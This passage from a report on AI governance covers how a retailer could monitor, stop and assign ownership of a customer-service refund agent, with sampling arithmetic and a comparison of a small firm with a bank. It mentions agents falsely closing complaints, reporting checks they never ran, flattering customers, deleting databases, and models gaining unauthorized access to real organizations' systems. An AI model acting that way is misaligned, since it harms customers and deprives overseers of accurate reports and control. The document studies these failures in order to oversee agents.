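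The tests in this allocation have better support than its choice of owners. Hospitals' experience supports testing a bought system on one's own cases, and the incidents with deleted databases support limits that hold even if the agent disobeys. The experiment with planted dangerous commands shows that approvers miss many of them. But no study shows that the head of customer service is a better owner than the head of engineering, or that a tester should report to risk management. Those choices are judgments about who has the relevant knowledge and who has a reason to ignore problems.

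### Who watches, who stops the agent and who hears of it

IMDA's sample allocation assigns monitoring after launch to the product team. The retailer's product team should monitor the agent, because it can correct a fault within hours. But the team is pleased with the falling closing times, so the tester should monitor the agent too. Each week the tester matches closed complaints against refunds and shipments, then reads the cases that don't match and a random sample of the rest. Customer service employees, who are likely to hear about false closures first, can send the tester anything odd and get an answer within two working days.

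At night, the on-call engineer may stop the agent without asking anyone. The retailer writes down some triggers in advance, such as refunds running at three times the usual hourly rate, but reasonable suspicion is enough. The engineer has one switch that removes the refund tool but lets the agent keep answering questions, and another that disables the agent's account. Removing the refund tool disrupts little, so an engineer who is unsure can do it without much worry. An agent that makes false promises could keep making them without the refund tool, so in that case the engineer needs to disable its account.

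The engineer stops the agent first, then phones the head of customer service. Security is told at once if an attacker may be involved, and legal and privacy are told if customers' money or data went to the wrong place. The tester and the morning shift get a written note before work starts. The chief executive learns of every stop the next day, and the board receives a quarterly list of failures, stops and overruled objections. If customers lost money, customer service tells them and reimburses them.

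An engineer who expects blame for a false alarm will hesitate to stop the system. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker may pull a cord to stop the factory without being punished. They also argue that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". The retailer should therefore run a drill every few months, at least once at night. The drill should include processing refunds by hand, because Baker McKenzie notes that staff can lose the basic knowledge needed to take over when an agent is unavailable.

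The people who manage AI risk in companies share this concern. Practitioners interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) feared agents that keep giving themselves tasks with no clear human owner to hit the "kill switch". They also noted how hard it is for a deployer to oversee every agent, a problem that remains even when each agent has a named owner.

### How many transcripts must somebody read?

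A tester who has no time to test owns the job only on paper. The time required depends mostly on how rare the failure is. Let *p* be the share of transcripts that contain a failure, and suppose the tester picks transcripts at random and always recognizes a failure. The chance that one transcript contains no failure is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* transcripts all contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

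1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a 95% chance, (1 − *p*)^*n* must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

| Share of transcripts with a failure | Transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | About 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 150 hours |

A failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to find. This is also why the retailer tests changes on 300 old complaints. If none of them goes wrong, the true failure rate on similar complaints is probably below 1%, though it may not be zero.

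Real testers need to read more transcripts because they don't recognize every failure. If a tester notices only half of them, a 1% failure rate looks like 0.5%, and the number of transcripts needed doubles to 598. A tester with one eight-hour day a week can read 160 transcripts, so 2,995 would take almost 19 weeks. By then the product manager may have changed the agent's instructions several times, and if so, the early transcripts would come from an outdated version.

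#### What automated screening adds and misses

Software can read every transcript and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose the refund agent has 10,000 conversations a week, and 10 of them contain a failure. The software flags 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the others, about 200. The tester reads these 208 transcripts in a little over ten hours and finds 8 failures. If the tester had read 208 random transcripts instead, the chance of finding even one failure would have been about 19%.

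For very rare failures, there is no practical alternative to automated scanning. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests in 2026 and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. A person picking transcripts at random would have had to read about 74,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one of the four. At three minutes each, that would take about 3,700 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. The fourth incident also means that the first count was too low.

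The two failures that the retailer's screen missed matter more if they are of the same kind. A screen built to find false closures may miss flattery every week, while the tester keeps seeing caught failures and thinks the screen is working well. The tester should also read about 100 unflagged transcripts a week, which takes five hours. After 13 weeks, these 1,300 transcripts would give a 95% chance of revealing any kind of failure that occurs in at least 0.23% of unflagged conversations. The tester could still miss rarer kinds, so the retailer should also plant failures and count how many the screen flags.

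Altogether the tester needs about 15 hours a week for reading, plus time to match records and rerun tests. If the retailer won't pay for that, it should give the agent fewer permissions. The figures for the screen are invented, so the retailer would have to measure its own. The same arithmetic works with any figures, as long as the transcripts are a random sample.

### Who should own alignment-relevant failures?

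Under the retailer's allocation, the manager who benefits from the agent is also responsible for its failures. This is debatable, and many organizations would give that responsibility to an independent team or a committee instead.

#### The business owner

The head of customer service knows what a wrong refund looks like, and can change the closing target, pay for more staff or withdraw the agent. Nobody else at the retailer can do all three without persuading another department. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) likewise places the lowest level of responsibility with the managers of individual AI products.

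The head of customer service has an obvious conflict of interest, because they promised savings and every false closure makes those savings look larger. Schuett cites critics of the three lines model who argue that people in the first line have historically had incentives to put profit ahead of reducing risk. The conflict can affect even an honest manager, who may dismiss a strange transcript as a one-off and move on to something more urgent.

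The retailer can reduce the conflict a good deal by judging the manager on whether complaints are still resolved a month later, and by leaving the search for failures to the tester. But the manager still decides how thoroughly to correct what the tester finds, so the tester can also veto a restart.

#### An independent risk or safety team

A team outside customer service has no stake in that department's savings. It can also become expert in how agents fail, and it sees several agents at once. If the refund agent and the warehouse agent both begin to report checks they never ran, the team may suspect the new model version, while each business owner would see only a fault in their own agent.

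Risk specialists' main weakness is their distance from the work. They may not know that a customer who accepts a voucher has been properly compensated. Schuett notes that they may not realize they see only what the first line chooses to show them. They can also slow the work down, and a product team may stop looking for failures once someone else is responsible for them.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* cites long-standing organizational theory in which the people who gather information and those who decide can be in different units. It also cites the economists Aghion and Tirole for the distinction between formal and real authority. If the risk team relies on customer service's summaries, customer service has the real authority, whatever the policy states. The risk team therefore needs its own access to transcripts and payment records, and its members should spend some weeks answering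 complaints. A deadline of two working days for ordinary changes would limit the delay.

These measures make the team good at judging failures, but it is still a poor owner. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes workers who become responsible for an AI system's outputs without the authority or support to act on them. A risk team would be in the same position if it had to answer for every false closure but could not change the closing target.

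#### A committee

Some failures belong to several departments. Suppose the refund agent refunds a customer for a broken lamp, and its message prompts the warehouse agent to send a new one. Each agent has done something its own department allows, but the customer now has both a refund and a replacement. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers when agents trigger one another's behavior. A committee with members from both departments could see the whole case and decide which department should fix the problem.

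Some evidence supports working across departments. In interviews with Schmitz and colleagues, officials in German agencies said projects were more successful and oversight smoother where expert steering teams brought reviewers into project management. These are a few people's judgments of their own projects, and such teams are much closer to the daily work than a council of executives.

A committee that meets monthly is too slow for a running agent. If the agent falsely closes 50 complaints a week, about 200 more customers will be waiting for their money by the next meeting. A committee also diffuses responsibility. Schuett quotes a common criticism of having several lines of defense: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". This criticism applies at least as well to a committee. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on an identifiable person for this reason.

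A committee can work if its chair may act between meetings and sign each decision, but then the chair is the owner and the other members are advisers. A committee is more useful for writing the rules that apply to all agents and for naming one owner when a failure involves several departments.

On balance, the business owner should correct failures and answer for them, provided that an independent tester looks for them and can stop the agent. This is a judgment, since in 2022 Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines model reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerned internal audit, including a survey of 37 chief audit executives in which managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units, though actual risk may not have fallen.

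### A firm of twenty people and a regulated bank

A firm of twenty people has no legal, privacy or security department, while a bank has several layers of each. Both can require much the same evidence for a decision and reopen it after much the same events, but different people have to do the work.

| Task | Firm of twenty | Regulated bank |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption, uses and going live | Founder, with a veto for the employee who answers customers | Executive in charge of the business line, with vetoes for compliance and independent validation |
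| Model, data and tools | The firm's engineer, after an outside specialist has checked the setup | Head of technology, with vetoes for validation, privacy and security |
| Instructions and other changes | Engineer, with a veto for the customer service employee | Product manager, with a veto for validation |
| Approval of single actions | The customer service employee approves every refund | Trained approvers, above a limit that the business executive sets |
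| Watching for unintended behavior | The customer service employee reads transcripts, and the bookkeeper matches refunds | Product team and validation, with automated screening |
| Stopping at night | The refund tool switches off automatically after working hours | Staff of an operations center that is open all night |
| Who hears of a failure | Founder and engineer the same day | Business executive, risk and compliance, and the regulator where rules require it |

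The small firm makes up for its lack of reviewers by giving the agent less power. The agent drafts refunds, and a person pays them. With 100 complaints a week, one employee can read every transcript in five hours, so the firm doesn't need to sample them. A failure that affects one complaint in a thousand would still turn up only about once in ten weeks. Somebody other than the engineer should hold the password to the backups, so that the agent's account cannot access them.

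The small firm's weak point is its lack of independent oversight. An employee who vetoes the founder's favorite project is objecting to the person who pays their salary. An outside accountant who checks 50 closed complaints every quarter would help a little, though that sample would probably reveal only common failures.

A bank can easily have the opposite problem of enough reviewers but too little testing. The Federal Reserve guidance says the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review, not on how the bank organizes its risk management. It also warns about conflicting incentives between the people who develop a model and those who validate it. Although the guidance excludes AI agents, a bank can sensibly apply the same ideas to them.

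For an agent that refunds disputed card fees, the validation team would run old disputes through the agent and compare its decisions with the final outcomes. A bank can staff the 150 hours of reading, which is a week's work for about four people. Internal audit should check whether the validators do this properly, without repeating their work. The guidance lets a bank use a model before validation if the need is urgent, as long as the bank limits its use or monitors it more closely. A suitable limit for this agent would be to let it draft refunds but not pay them.

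Banks with many vetoes also risk long delays, and the German officials' accounts suggest that teams may then tell reviewers less. Each reviewer should have a deadline. If a reviewer misses it, the question should go to the business executive's superior, and the missed deadline should not count as approval.

In Singapore, a bank would also have to plan around the central bank's new timetable. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) finalized its 2025 proposed guidelines on October 7, 2026, as Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists start dates of October 2027 for the parts on oversight and risk management systems and October 2028 for those on life cycle controls. In the draft, MAS expected early warning triggers, the ability to deactivate a system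 and a new validation after significant changes, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth*. A bank that did only what was required by each deadline could therefore have clear accountability for its agent a year before it had the life cycle controls. It would do better to finish the tests and the stop drill before anyone signs.
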